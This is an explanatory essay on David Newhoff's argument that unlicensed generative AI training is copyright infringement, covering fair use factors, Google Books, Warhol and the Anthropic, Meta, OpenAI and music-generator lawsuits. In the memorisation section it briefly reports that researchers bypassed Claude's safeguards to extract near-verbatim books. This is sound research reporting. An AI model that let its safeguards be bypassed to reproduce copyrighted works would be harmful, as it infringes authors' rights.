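# David Newhoff's argument that unlicensed generative AI training is copyright infringement

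## Who David Newhoff is and the copyright law behind the argument

David Newhoff is a writer and copyright advocate who runs the blog The Illusion of More. Since February 2023 he has argued that technology companies infringe copyright when they copy protected works, without a licence, to train generative AI. To train a generative AI model, a developer runs copies of many existing works through it and adjusts its internal numbers so that it can produce new text, images, music or video, called its output. Writers, artists, record labels and news publishers have sued AI developers in US federal courts, where most of the argument is about fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying.

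Newhoff's background is in film production and communications. He is not a lawyer, as he confirmed in 2021 on *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?*, an episode of the library radio show Lost in the Stacks. He began writing about copyright in late 2011, during the fight over SOPA and PIPA, two anti-piracy bills then before Congress, and started the blog some months later. Its title is a retort to the promise that more content and more access would make life better. In 2020 he published a book about a portrait of Oscar Wilde that the photographer Napoleon Sarony took in 1882. A lithographic company copied the picture, Sarony sued, and the Supreme Court held that a photograph could have an author even though a machine had done much of the work. In his writing on AI, Newhoff returns to the question of how much a person must contribute when a machine makes the picture.

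Newhoff has ties to the copyright lobby and a business in the field. The author's biography for *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?* lists work with the Copyright Alliance and CreativeFuture, two groups that campaign for stronger copyright, and with an intellectual property centre at George Mason's law school. Another biography, carried by the bookseller World of Books, traces his copyright writing to a consulting relationship with the Copyright Alliance. Newhoff also founded RightsClick, a service that helps creators register works and pursue infringers, with Steven Tepp, a former Copyright Office lawyer. The Authors Guild advertised its webinar *Copyright Registration 101 with RightsClick* by citing the AI company Anthropic's settlement with authors as a reason to register on time. Newhoff therefore has a commercial interest in creators enforcing their rights, as well as a settled view that they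 should. He dislikes the label "maximalist" and told the radio show that he starts "from a position of status quo". His commercial interest is relevant, but anyone can check his argument against the statute and the cases.

Newhoff first made that argument in *Why Machine Training AI with Protected Works is Not Fair Use* and restated it in 2024 in *Music Making Gen AI*. Copying protected works to train generative AI without a licence infringes the owner's exclusive right to make copies, unless a defence excuses it. Newhoff argues that fair use does not excuse it, because copyright and fair use both exist to promote authorship, which US law limits to humans, and these systems replace human authors. He concludes that courts should refuse the defence to the developers of such systems, although a tool that helps a person create might still qualify.

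### The right to make copies

Section 106 of the U.S. Copyright Act gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights, such as the right to display it publicly. The most important for training is the reproduction right in section 106(1), under which only the owner may copy the work or allow others to. Anyone who copies protected expression without permission commits prima facie infringement, meaning that the copying infringes unless the defendant proves a defence such as fair use. This applies even if the copier never sells the copy or shows it to anyone. The right covers only the particular way an author expresses something, so anyone may use the work's facts, ideas and style.

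An early ruling shows why lawsuits over AI have concentrated on the copies made for training. In October 2023, Judge William Orrick, in California, dismissed most of a class action by three visual artists. He doubted their theory that every image from an image generator is an unlicensed adaptation of the images used in training, since an adaptation has to resemble the original. But he let one of the artists, Sarah Andersen, proceed with her claim that Stability AI had copied her work during training. The other two lost their copyright claims because they had not registered the works they sued over, as Newhoff explained in *AI "Training" Still an Open Copyright Question*. Orrick decided only that Andersen's allegation was plausible enough to go forward, and did not rule on fair use.

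Building a model involves copying at several points. A developer first collects works by scraping websites, downloading files or taking over an existing dataset, and stores complete copies on its servers. Engineers then strip out menus and page numbers, delete duplicates and convert the text into numerical units, and each pass can write a new version of the work. During training, computers load these versions into memory in batches, the model predicts (for instance) the next word of a passage, and the software adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the error. Lawyers disagree about whether the finished model also contains copies. Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, treats the encoding of works in a model as a reproduction separate from the making of the training set. *Talkin' Bout AI Generation* (2025) describes the whole process as a supply chain, in which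 early choices affect who is responsible for an infringement further down. The source of the copies can also matter. According to *Training on Trial* (2026), one federal judge found the use of pirated books infringing in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, while another, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, did not treat the unlawful source as decisive.

### Fair use and its four factors

Hardly anyone denies that developers make such copies without permission. Kevin Madigan, who sides with copyright owners in a memo for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, concludes that fair use is "the only question that really matters" in these lawsuits (Madigan's *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement* counted more than forty of them). Section 107 of the Copyright Act provides that a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright" and lists criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of typical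 purposes. Having one of these purposes doesn't guarantee that a use is fair, so a teacher who photocopies a whole textbook for the class may still lose in court.

The defendant has to prove fair use, so gaps in the evidence count against the copier. Judge Stephanos Bibas applied that rule in 2025 to Ross Intelligence, which had copied more than 2,000 case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival search tool. In *Reversal in Thomson Reuters Case May Bode Well For Copyright Owners*, Newhoff quotes Bibas faulting Ross for failing to show that its copying would not harm the owner's markets.

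A court must consider four factors when deciding whether a use is fair. Suppose a newspaper critic reviews a new crime novel and quotes six sentences from it without permission. The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Quoting for criticism favours fair use, though the newspaper's commercial purpose weighs somewhat against it. The second factor, the nature of the work, weighs against the critic because a novel is highly creative and copyright protects creative work more strongly than factual work. The third is the amount used in relation to the whole. Six sentences from a 300-page book is very little, but judges also ask whether the copier took the "heart" of the work, so six sentences that name the murderer would count for more than six about the weather. The fourth factor is the effect on the work's potential market or value. A harsh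 review may well reduce the novel's sales, but that loss does not count because the review does not give readers a substitute for the book.

If the newspaper also printed the last four chapters underneath the review, the novel would be just as creative, but the newspaper would have copied more of it, criticism would no longer explain the copying, and some readers would not buy the book. A change in one factor tends to change the others, and judges weigh all four together, case by case and without a formula. They have usually given the most weight to the fourth factor, the effect on the market, and the least to the second, the nature of the work.

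### Two ways for a use to be transformative

Much of the dispute over the first factor concerns the word "transformative," which does not appear in section 107. Judges call a use transformative when its purpose or character differs from the original's in a way that helps to justify the copying. Madigan cites a study by Jiarui Liu of decisions before 2023, in which courts that found a use transformative also found fair use 94 percent of the time. Madigan takes this as evidence that one part of the first factor had come to override the rest of the test. The figure could also mean that judges called uses transformative after deciding that the copying was fair.

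Newhoff explains in *The Generative AI Fair Use Defense Under Google Books* that there are two ways to qualify. In one, the copier creates new expression that comments on the original. The standard example is *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), in which the Supreme Court sided with the rap group 2 Live Crew over its parody of a Roy Orbison song. A parodist has to borrow from the song for listeners to get the joke, and that need helps to justify the copying.

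In the other, the copier leaves the work unchanged but uses it for a new purpose, such as making it searchable. This route has always been more controversial. In its petition to the Supreme Court over Google's book-scanning project, the Authors Guild (2015) claimed that three federal appeals courts required new expression, while three accepted word-for-word copying for a different purpose. The Court declined to hear the case. It later found fair use in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), where Google had reused parts of a programming interface to build a new software platform, but Newhoff pointed out in comments to the Copyright Office that the Court had tailored that ruling to computer programs.

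### Google Books

The Authors Guild wanted to overturn the Second Circuit's decision in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). Starting in 2004, Google scanned more than 20 million books from major research libraries, many of them still in copyright, and indexed their full text. It did not ask the authors or pay them. Anyone could search for a word, see which books used it and how often, and read up to three "snippets" of about an eighth of a page from each book. To make it hard to piece a book together from snippets, Google showed the same ones when a search was repeated and permanently hid one snippet on every page and one full page in ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, because a single snippet might be all the reader needed. The libraries could download digital copies of the books they had supplied.

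The Authors Guild and three individual authors sued Google and lost. Judge Pierre Leval, writing for the appeals court, held that copying books to make them searchable was transformative because the tool gave the public information about the books without offering a substantial substitute for them. Google's profit motive did not change that, and neither did its copying of entire books, since the public could see so little of each. The court accepted that snippets might cost an author some sales but, as quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc.*, found them too "cumbersome, disjointed, and incomplete" to replace a purchase. Leval also rejected the authors' complaint about lost licence fees, because the existing licensing markets involved very different functions from Google's and an author has no exclusive right to supply information about her own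 book.

Leval begins his opinion by writing that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use", and he approves the snippets only "under present conditions". AI developers rely on this decision more than on any other. Newhoff accepts that the search tool helps authors but denies that generative AI does anything comparable.

### Warhol v. Goldsmith

Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court addressed new expression in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 the magazine Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let Andy Warhol base an illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol made fifteen more works from the same photograph. In 2016 the foundation that manages Warhol's art licensed one of them, *Orange Prince*, to the publisher Condé Nast for a magazine story about Prince. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use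 Center's summary of the case, the foundation received $10,000 and Goldsmith received nothing. When she objected, the foundation sued for a declaration that it had done nothing unlawful.

The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the first factor did not favour the foundation. Goldsmith's photograph and the licensed silkscreen served much the same purpose, illustrating magazine stories about Prince, and the licence was commercial. Warhol had given the portrait a new look and perhaps a new meaning, but because the purposes were so close, the foundation needed a further reason for using this particular photograph, and it had none. Newhoff reads the decision as requiring transformative expression to comment on the work it borrows from. That goes a little further than the Court did, because although comment on the original is the most familiar justification for borrowing, the majority left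 room for others.

The ruling is also narrower than its reputation suggests. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2023) noted that it covers only the 2016 licence and only the first factor, and that the Court expressed "no opinion" on the creation, display or sale of Warhol's originals. *Google Books* therefore still stands, though Newhoff suspects that *Warhol* has "sharpened, if not narrowed" the boundary that *Google Books* tested. Since *Warhol*, a court has to identify the specific use in dispute, compare its purpose with that of the original, and weigh the degree of difference against the commercial character of the use. With generative AI, even the first step is contentious, because the use could be copying books to adjust a model's numbers or producing new writing for sale.

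## Why Newhoff says training infringes and cannot promote authorship

Newhoff was slow to take a position on whether training infringes the reproduction right, but his view on fair use has changed little since his first post.

### Whether training makes infringing copies

In that post, published in February 2023, Newhoff allowed that a court might find no reproduction, because a system might turn works into data too quickly for even a "fleeting" copy to exist in law. The Copyright Act gives this idea some support, since it counts something as a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". Text that passes through a computer's memory for an instant may not qualify. But Newhoff conceded more than he had to, because developers also store complete copies on their servers before training begins.

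A year later, in posts including *"Fair Use" is Not a Great Business Plan*, he still called infringement of the reproduction right "the nail-biting question of the moment". He thought the New York Times's new lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft was arguably the strongest copyright case yet against an AI developer, because the newspaper could show its articles next to nearly identical text from ChatGPT. He was less sure about a class action that nonfiction authors Nicholas Basbanes and Nicholas Gage filed just over a week later. He thought their cause was just, but they had no matching output to show a court.

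By mid-2024, Newhoff's doubts had faded. When record labels sued the music generator Udio, he wrote that the company seemed unable to plausibly claim that it had not infringed. In early 2025, in *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that most unlicensed training on protected works "should be held to be mass copyright infringement", with no exemption for fair use.

In January 2024 Newhoff treated verbatim output as the main proof of copying. His later position has better support, because an author can sue over the file the developer downloaded even if the model never reproduces the book. Defenders of fair use, as Charlesworth notes, argue instead that the machine learns only information that copyright does not protect.

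Newhoff also argues that any company that pleads fair use has "effectively assumed" that it may be liable. Stout (2026) similarly reasons that a developer would not need the defence unless it had infringed. But a defendant can deny infringing and plead fair use in case the court disagrees, so the plea alone does not show that it infringed. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that copyright covered the code Google had copied, and then found the use fair.

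The legal scholar Oren Bracha argues that both sides are having the wrong debate, because copying strictly for training falls outside the subject matter that copyright protects and so does not infringe. If he is right, developers need no defence, and Newhoff's argument about fair use is irrelevant. However, the judges who ruled on training in 2025 decided their cases on fair use.

### How much of a work a model retains

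Copies inside the finished model are harder to establish because a model holds numbers rather than text. But if a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model can end up predicting it word for word, which researchers call memorisation. According to Akin's *New York Times Accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of Copyright Infringement* (2023), the Times alleges that OpenAI's models encode memorised copies of its articles in their internal numbers. The newspaper filed an exhibit, *One Hundred Examples of GPT-4 Memorizing Content from the New York Times* (2023), that prints passages from its articles alongside GPT-4's versions, including one from an article about why Apple makes its products overseas.

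OpenAI replied that memorisation is "a rare failure of the learning process" and that users should not manipulate its models into repeating articles, according to a statement quoted by the publishing commentator Jane Friedman. In a November filing, OpenAI (2025) added that the news publishers had asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and that by their own admission more than 99.99 percent had nothing to do with their claims about infringing output. At most 2,000 of the conversations, then, might be relevant to those claims. But the figure measures how often users receive such text, and a model may be able to produce an article that nobody asks for. Several other publishers, including Ziff Davis and the owner of Mother Jones, are suing alongside the Times. PPC Land reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have asked the judge to end the case.

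In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues gave models short passages from books and calculated how likely each model was to continue with the exact words that followed. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce a 50-token excerpt (a few dozen words) at least half the time. The figure was 0.13 percent for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang tested commercial systems. After they bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it produced some entire books almost verbatim. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced only about 4 percent of the first Harry Potter novel before refusing to continue.

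European courts, whose rulings don't bind American judges, have disagreed about what this means in law. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held in November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because the model did not store Getty's photographs. A week later, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics, which the models could reproduce in response to simple prompts.

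Newhoff's charge of *mass* infringement is safer when it concerns the copies made for training, because developers copy every work they use, while memorisation varies greatly from book to book. Memorisation can still affect whether training is fair use. Petersen (2025) points out that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* ruled for the company on training after finding that Claude did not reproduce the plaintiffs' books for its users.

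### The argument from authorship

Newhoff's main argument would apply even to a model that never repeated a sentence. As he set it out in February 2023, it runs as follows:

1. Copyright exists to promote new authorship, and fair use serves the same end by leaving later authors room to build on earlier ones.
2. US law recognises only human beings as authors.
3. Nobody is the author of what a generative AI system produces. The machine is not human, and neither the developer nor the person who types a prompt determines the particular expression that comes out.
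4. Copying works to build such a system therefore cannot promote authorship, so the developer cannot claim fair use.

Newhoff wanted judges to reject the defence on this ground at summary judgment, without a trial. He added that these systems will probably compete with or replace at least some human creators, and that a project that reduces the number of working authors is "devastating" to the purpose of copyright.

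He applied this argument only to some systems. He imagined two products, AI Alpha, which creates with little or no human direction, and AI Beta, which helps people create without replacing them. Beta's developer might have a good fair use defence, but Alpha's should not benefit from it. Later in 2023, in *The Generative AI Fair Use Defense Under Google Books*, he gave Anna Indiana, an AI "singer/songwriter", as a primitive example of what developers were aiming for. If they expect their tools to make creative works with no human involvement, he wrote, he would "die on that hill".

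### Whether fair use requires new authorship

Some well-established fair uses produce no authored work. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court held that people could record television programmes at home to watch later, though they created nothing new by doing so. Section 107 itself mentions "multiple copies for classroom use", and a teacher who photocopies a poem for a class creates no new work either. In a post on the Sony case, Newhoff argues that a video recorder is very unlike a generative AI, and that the Court's reasoning was specific to that machine. That may be true, but the home recording in *Sony* was still fair use even though it produced no new authorship.

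Newhoff can avoid the difficulty by accepting that a use may promote authorship indirectly. He evidently accepts this already, since he defends *Google Books* on the ground that authors use the search tool for research. By that standard, a language model's help in repairing a novelist's draft should count in its developer's favour. A court would then have to weigh the model's help to authors against the harm it does them, which requires evidence about how people use it.

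The first step also depends on how one reads the Constitution, which gives Congress power over copyright to "promote the Progress of Science". Newhoff substitutes "authorship" for "science" because nobody now calls a song or a painting science. But in the eighteenth century "science" meant knowledge in general, and Judge Leval wrote in *Google Books* that the public is copyright's ultimate beneficiary. On that view, authorship is a means of increasing what the public knows and can enjoy, and other means might count too. Anthropic argued in *Bartz* that copyright law "not only allows, but encourages" its kind of training, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI denies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the case is about "human authorship versus AI" and cites benefits to medical research and small businesses.

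Newhoff answers the point about medicine well. He argues that a medical discovery may be valuable but isn't the kind of progress copyright exists to promote, and that no court has stretched fair use to cover general scientific exploration. He has more trouble with the argument in Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training* that a court should ask whether the model itself is a new creation with its own purpose. Newhoff finds no author for the songs and stories a model produces, but a judge who considers the model itself will find a product that people designed and built.

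### People who create with AI

Newhoff's claim that an author must be human is well supported. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that his "Creativity Machine" made on its own, and the Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

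But the rule decides who can own the output, and fair use is a defence for whoever copied the input. Newhoff claimed in 2023 that a broad fair use defence for training "asks the courts to vest rights in non-humans". It doesn't, because the defence would protect the developer and give the machine no rights. In early 2025 Newhoff himself noted that whether an AI-assisted work has an author is a separate question from whether the training was lawful. He needs another reason to connect them, and the best one he gives is that the output displaces human authors.

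The claim that nobody authors the output is also too broad for many uses of AI. The Copyright Office addressed these uses in its January 2025 report on copyrightability, which Newhoff welcomed. If AI only assists an author, for instance by correcting the colour in a set of photographs, the work keeps full protection. If AI generates the whole work, there is no copyright. If a work combines human and AI contributions, people can claim what they contributed, including how they selected and arranged AI-generated material, but must disclaim the rest.

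The Office compared generating an image from a prompt to a roll of the dice, and reasoned that a user who revises a prompt many times is still only accepting the system's interpretation. It left open whether better tools could give users enough control to count as authors. The artist Jason Allen is challenging the Office in court over an image he made with AI. He argues that his prompts were deliberate steps towards a picture he already had in mind. The law firm Sterne Kessler considers the line between AI-assisted and AI-generated work still contested.

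In late 2023 Newhoff took a more generous view than the Office, accepting that a set of prompts might express enough creative choices to amount to authorship, and that this use of AI could favour the developer. In the summer of 2025, in *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law*, he gave more weight to the case against the developer. He argued that when online videos combine a human-written script with AI-generated pictures and sound, the generated parts will generally have no copyright, so the AI product that made them does not promote copyright's purpose. Yet under the Office's approach the script keeps its protection, and its writer is an author who used AI to produce the work. Newhoff added that many of these creators work for a share of advertising revenue and so "live outside the copyright system". But advertising also funded much of broadcast television,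 whose scripts undoubtedly had authors.

### A general rule in a case-by-case doctrine

Newhoff has always insisted that judges decide fair use on the facts of each case, with "no blanket exceptions". A rule that developers of generative AI can never claim fair use would be as sweeping as a blanket exception. His contrast between Alpha and Beta is meant to avoid such a rule, but one product can be both. ChatGPT can write a story from a single sentence or check the grammar of a novelist's own manuscript. Lee (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, quoted the *Kadrey* ruling's description of language models as tools with many uses. *Talkin' Bout AI Generation* warns against reasoning from the term "generative AI", because the systems it covers behave differently and raise different legal issues.

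By 2025 Newhoff accepted that the same tool can help or harm authorship, and he doubted that courts could gather enough facts to tell which it mostly does. That uncertainty should count against the developer, who has to prove fair use. His argument is more persuasive as a presumption, which a developer could rebut by showing how people use its product, than as a rule that ends the case before a judge considers the four fair use factors.

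His view of legislation supports the same conclusion. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Roger Lynch, the chief executive of Condé Nast, asked Congress to "clarify" that using publishers' content for AI training is not fair use. Senator Josh Hawley thought this reasonable. Newhoff opposed the change because the statute has never declared a type of use always or never fair, and because the change would be unjust to a developer whose facts favoured the defence. He wrote that even if OpenAI beat the Times, amending section 107 would make no sense, and publishers would more likely seek a new section of the Act written for the new harm. His position is sensible, but it assumes that some developers could have facts in their favour, and none would if training could never promote authorship.

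Hawley went further in July 2025, when he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar AI companies from training on copyrighted works without permission, according to Hawley's office. Others shared Newhoff's earlier caution. Robertson (2025), in *As US Senator Hawley pitches action on AI and copyright*, reported that people on both sides of the training dispute wanted Congress to stay out of it.

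In his 2024 post on Udio, Newhoff called his argument a "threshold, constitutional question" but assumed that courts would skip it and apply the ordinary fair use analysis, as they did in 2025. By the summer of 2025 he had made the argument part of that analysis, asking courts to give "considerable weight" to whether a use furthers copyright's purpose. The Copyright Office had already quoted him in its 2025 report on training. Its section on market dilution, the harm from a flood of competing works, includes his comment that a threat to authorship cannot promote its progress.

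### Creative works copied whole

Newhoff expects the first and fourth fair use factors, purpose and market effect, to decide these cases. He thinks the other two favour the copyright owners. In the Udio case, he wrote, the second factor favours the record labels because sound recordings are highly expressive, and the third favours them because the company apparently copied many recordings in full.

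He is probably right about the second factor, but it carries little weight. In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that it favored the novelists and other authors who had sued Meta, and they still lost. In the Ross case, which did not involve generative AI, Judge Bibas found that it favored Ross because the Westlaw case summaries it had copied were not very creative, but he ruled against Ross anyway. As Debevoise (2025) reported, Bibas wrote that "factor two matters less than the others".

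The third factor is less secure than Newhoff's first remark suggests. He wrote that if a court finds the purpose transformative, this factor could favour the defendant even when whole works were copied, because judges ask whether the amount copied was reasonable for the purpose. Chhabria found that the factor favoured Meta, which had copied entire books, reasoning that a whole book trains a model better than half of one. The Copyright Office may have made such findings easier by stating that training on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative", a line quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use Amid Major Leadership Shakeup* (2025).

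Judges also consider how much of the work reaches the public. Google could scan entire books because its users saw only snippets, and Bibas found that the third factor favored Ross because its customers never saw Westlaw's summaries. A developer can make the same argument if its model doesn't reproduce its training text, but the argument will be harder to make if users can extract most of a novel.

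## Whether training has a different purpose: Google Books and human learning

AI developers argue that copying a book to build a model, like Google's scanning of books, serves a different purpose from publishing the book. Newhoff agrees that *Google Books* is the precedent they need, but in a late 2023 post on The Illusion of More, he pointed to three differences that he thinks prevent them from relying on it.

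### How Newhoff distinguishes Google Books

Google's search tool gave people information about the books Google had copied, and Newhoff notes that the court's ruling on the purpose of the copying depended substantially on this. In training, he argues, the information taken from the copied works only "informs" the machine. He gives the example of an image generator trained on Renaissance paintings. It makes images that look like paintings of the period, but it doesn't offer users new ways to learn about Renaissance painting or direct them to a particular work.

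Newhoff concedes in a footnote that this oversimplifies what AI can do, and it is wrong about language models, since people often ask ChatGPT about history, medicine and the plots of novels. A narrower version of the point is more convincing. Google supplied information about identifiable books, which might lead a reader to buy one, while a model that answers from its training usually can't identify the texts its answer draws on.

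Even so, courts have found fair use where the copying gave the public no information about the original. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied Sega's game cartridges to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit allowed this, although the new games competed with Sega's. But Accolade wanted only technical requirements, which copyright does not protect. AI developers who rely on the case have to show that training also takes only unprotected material.

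Newhoff also argues that Google's tool helps authors, whereas a machine that produces songs or stories by itself may replace them. He makes an exception for tools that help people create, as he did with the imaginary AI Beta. In 2024 he wrote that when a person uses AI to make "an expressive work of her own mental conception", there is a much stronger case that the product promotes authorship. He had earlier mentioned someone who uploads her own work and uses AI to modify it.

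The last difference Newhoff raises is that Google's tool was complete and its purpose clear when the court ruled in 2015, while AI products keep changing. He predicted that judges would decide the current cases before they knew whether a particular generator mostly helped authors or replaced them. That is a good reason for narrow rulings but a weaker reason to refuse the defence altogether, because a judge can rule on the product in evidence and leave later versions for later cases. Judge Leval did something similar when he approved Google's snippets only under the conditions at the time.

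### Recordings copied to make recordings

Newhoff's distinction is clearest in music. In June 2024 the major record labels sued Suno and Udio, two companies whose models generate songs from short descriptions. Newhoff wrote on The Illusion of More that Google copied books to make a research tool, while Udio copied recordings to make other recordings, and that people listen to both the copied recordings and the generated ones for pleasure.

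Newhoff anticipated a good reply: Udio could argue that its songs are no more a substitute for the labels' recordings than a Beyoncé song is for a Taylor Swift song. Any two pop songs share a purpose at that level, and Beyoncé doesn't need Swift's permission to compete with her. The comparison therefore helps Newhoff only if he also points to the copying. Beyoncé can write a song without duplicating Swift's recordings, but Udio built its model by duplicating other people's.

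Newhoff also conceded that Udio would have a stronger case if it could show that it mainly provided a tool for would-be musicians. He found this unpersuasive because Udio and Suno aimed their products at consumers who wanted a song from a few simple prompts. But usage records could disprove this claim about how customers behave.

Some of the labels have since made deals. Boisvert (2026) reports in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that Warner settled with Suno, which now trains on licensed music. Universal settled with Udio and agreed to build a licensed platform that artists can choose to join, according to the website AI Musicpreneur.

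The remaining disputes have grown. Universal and Sony sued Suno again in September 2026, arguing that it had found a roundabout way to train its v6 models on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). The new suit covers 60,202 more recordings. Suno admits that it trained on millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with a downloading program, but it pleads fair use (PayAuthors, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026). On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until the judge decides fair use in the first (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). Sony has also brought a second case against Udio, after failing to expand its first (Law360, *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*).

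### Copying that nobody reads

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, offers the best answer to Newhoff. He argues that copyright protects authors against others communicating their original expression to the public, so copying that never communicates it, which he calls non-expressive use, should usually be fair use. A plagiarism checker, for example, stores students' essays in full, but only to compare them with new ones, and nobody reads the stored copies for their prose. A federal appeals court held in 2009 that one such service's copying was fair use. In *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023), Sag extends the principle to models that learn general patterns from many works and don't reproduce any of them.

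Sag asks whether anyone receives an author's expression without permission. On this view, Newhoff is wrong to ask whether a product helps authors or replaces them. In a statement that Newhoff quotes on The Illusion of More, Sag and two colleagues argued that when AI models produce output that resembles nothing in the training data, it is "lawful competition for the works on which they are trained".

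Sag acknowledges that models memorise some works, and he warns that image generators are especially likely to reproduce famous characters such as Snoopy. A harder problem for his view that training is a "non-expressive" use is that developers want the expression. A plagiarism checker works just as well on a badly written essay, but the judge in *Bartz* found that Anthropic valued well-written books because its customers wanted Claude to write well. When a developer chooses a novel for its prose, "non-expressive" is a strained description of the use, even if no customer sees a sentence of the novel.

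Lee also defends training by arguing that building a new technology counts as a further purpose under *Warhol*. In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, he traces training on huge collections to university researchers, who found after decades of work that larger and more diverse datasets produced better models. Companies took up the practice later.

Newhoff reasonably answers that a use is transformative because its purpose differs from that of the works copied, not because the technology is new or beneficial. Napster was new too, and its users still infringed copyright when they swapped songs. Lee's history explains why developers need so many works, but a company that sells a song generator has a purpose beyond research, and a court also has to consider that purpose.

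### Bartz v. Anthropic

Judge William Alsup, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sided with Anthropic on training in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, had sued the company. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded them. It kept the files in a central library and used selections from them to train its models.

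Alsup ruled on each kind of copying separately. He held that training was fair use and "spectacularly" transformative, because Anthropic used the books to map statistical relationships between fragments of text so that Claude could write new text. He allowed the scanning of printed books on the narrower ground that Anthropic had bought them and replaced each paper copy with a digital one that took up less space and was easier to search.

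The pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought those books, and it kept them even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup wrote that the Copyright Act contains no "carveout" for AI companies. He doubted that a developer could ever excuse piracy by pointing to a later fair use, but he didn't need to decide that, because Anthropic had kept the books for other purposes too.

Alsup's ruling on training is narrower than its language suggests. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Anthropic had installed filters to prevent this. Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the books almost word for word, but still found the training fair because none of that text reached the public. He compared the filters to Google's limits on snippets and wrote that infringing output would make "a different case".

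Alsup and Newhoff start from much the same principle. Alsup wrote that the Copyright Act "seeks to advance original works of authorship", but he never asked whether Claude's output has an author. He accepted that Claude could help less capable writers produce competing work as good as the plaintiffs'. By Newhoff's own concession, such help should count in Anthropic's favour. But Alsup gave little attention to Newhoff's strongest point. He thought training could hardly be further from the ordinary use of a book, which is true of the calculations but less true of the product, since people read what Claude writes.

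Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies, but Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Authors and publishers filed claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible books, leaving about $3,100 a book after legal fees and costs. By default, an author whose publishing contract is still in force splits the money equally with the publisher. Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) reports that the first payments, of $2,203.56 a book, went out in late November. The rest is due after Anthropic makes its final deposit. Several law firms have appealed over fees, and a class member has appealed over the terms.

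The settlement concerned piracy, and Anthropic had already won on training. Because the settlement ended the case, no appeals court has reviewed Alsup's ruling on training. About a hundred authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own lawsuits.

### One novel copied three ways

Suppose a company buys a second-hand crime novel, scans it and adds the scan to a public search index. Someone who types "arsenic" learns that the word appears on nine pages. Newhoff would allow this, because people can use the index to learn about the book and it may help another writer with research. Alsup would allow it too, as long as users saw no more of the novel than Google's snippets would show.

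Now suppose the company uses the scan to train a model, and a novelist asks the model to edit her manuscript. It points out that the detective's eyes change colour in chapter six and suggests a shorter opening. She is still the author, so Newhoff would think the company had a good claim to fair use. Alsup would also find the training fair, but he would ask whether the model had given her passages from the crime novel, not who wrote the manuscript.

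If the company instead trains a model to turn a one-line request into a complete detective story, Newhoff would refuse the defence, because the company copied a novel to make novels without a novelist. Alsup would allow it, provided the new story didn't reproduce protected expression from the copied novel.

The source of the book matters more to Alsup than to Newhoff. If the company had taken the novel from a pirate site and kept it in a permanent library, Alsup would hold that the copy was infringing, regardless of what the company built. Newhoff's test depends on what the product is for, so piracy would not change its result.

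The example also shows a practical problem with Newhoff's test. The same model may both edit and write, and the company copies the crime novel before it has any customers, so whether the copying was lawful could depend on what people later ask the model to do. Alsup avoids this problem only by treating the replacement of authors as irrelevant to the purpose of training.

### Whether training resembles human learning

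Alsup supported his ruling by comparing training with reading. People read books, remember them and later write their own, and he called it "unthinkable" to charge them each time they drew on what they had read. When the authors complained that AI would produce an explosion of competing works, he replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same.

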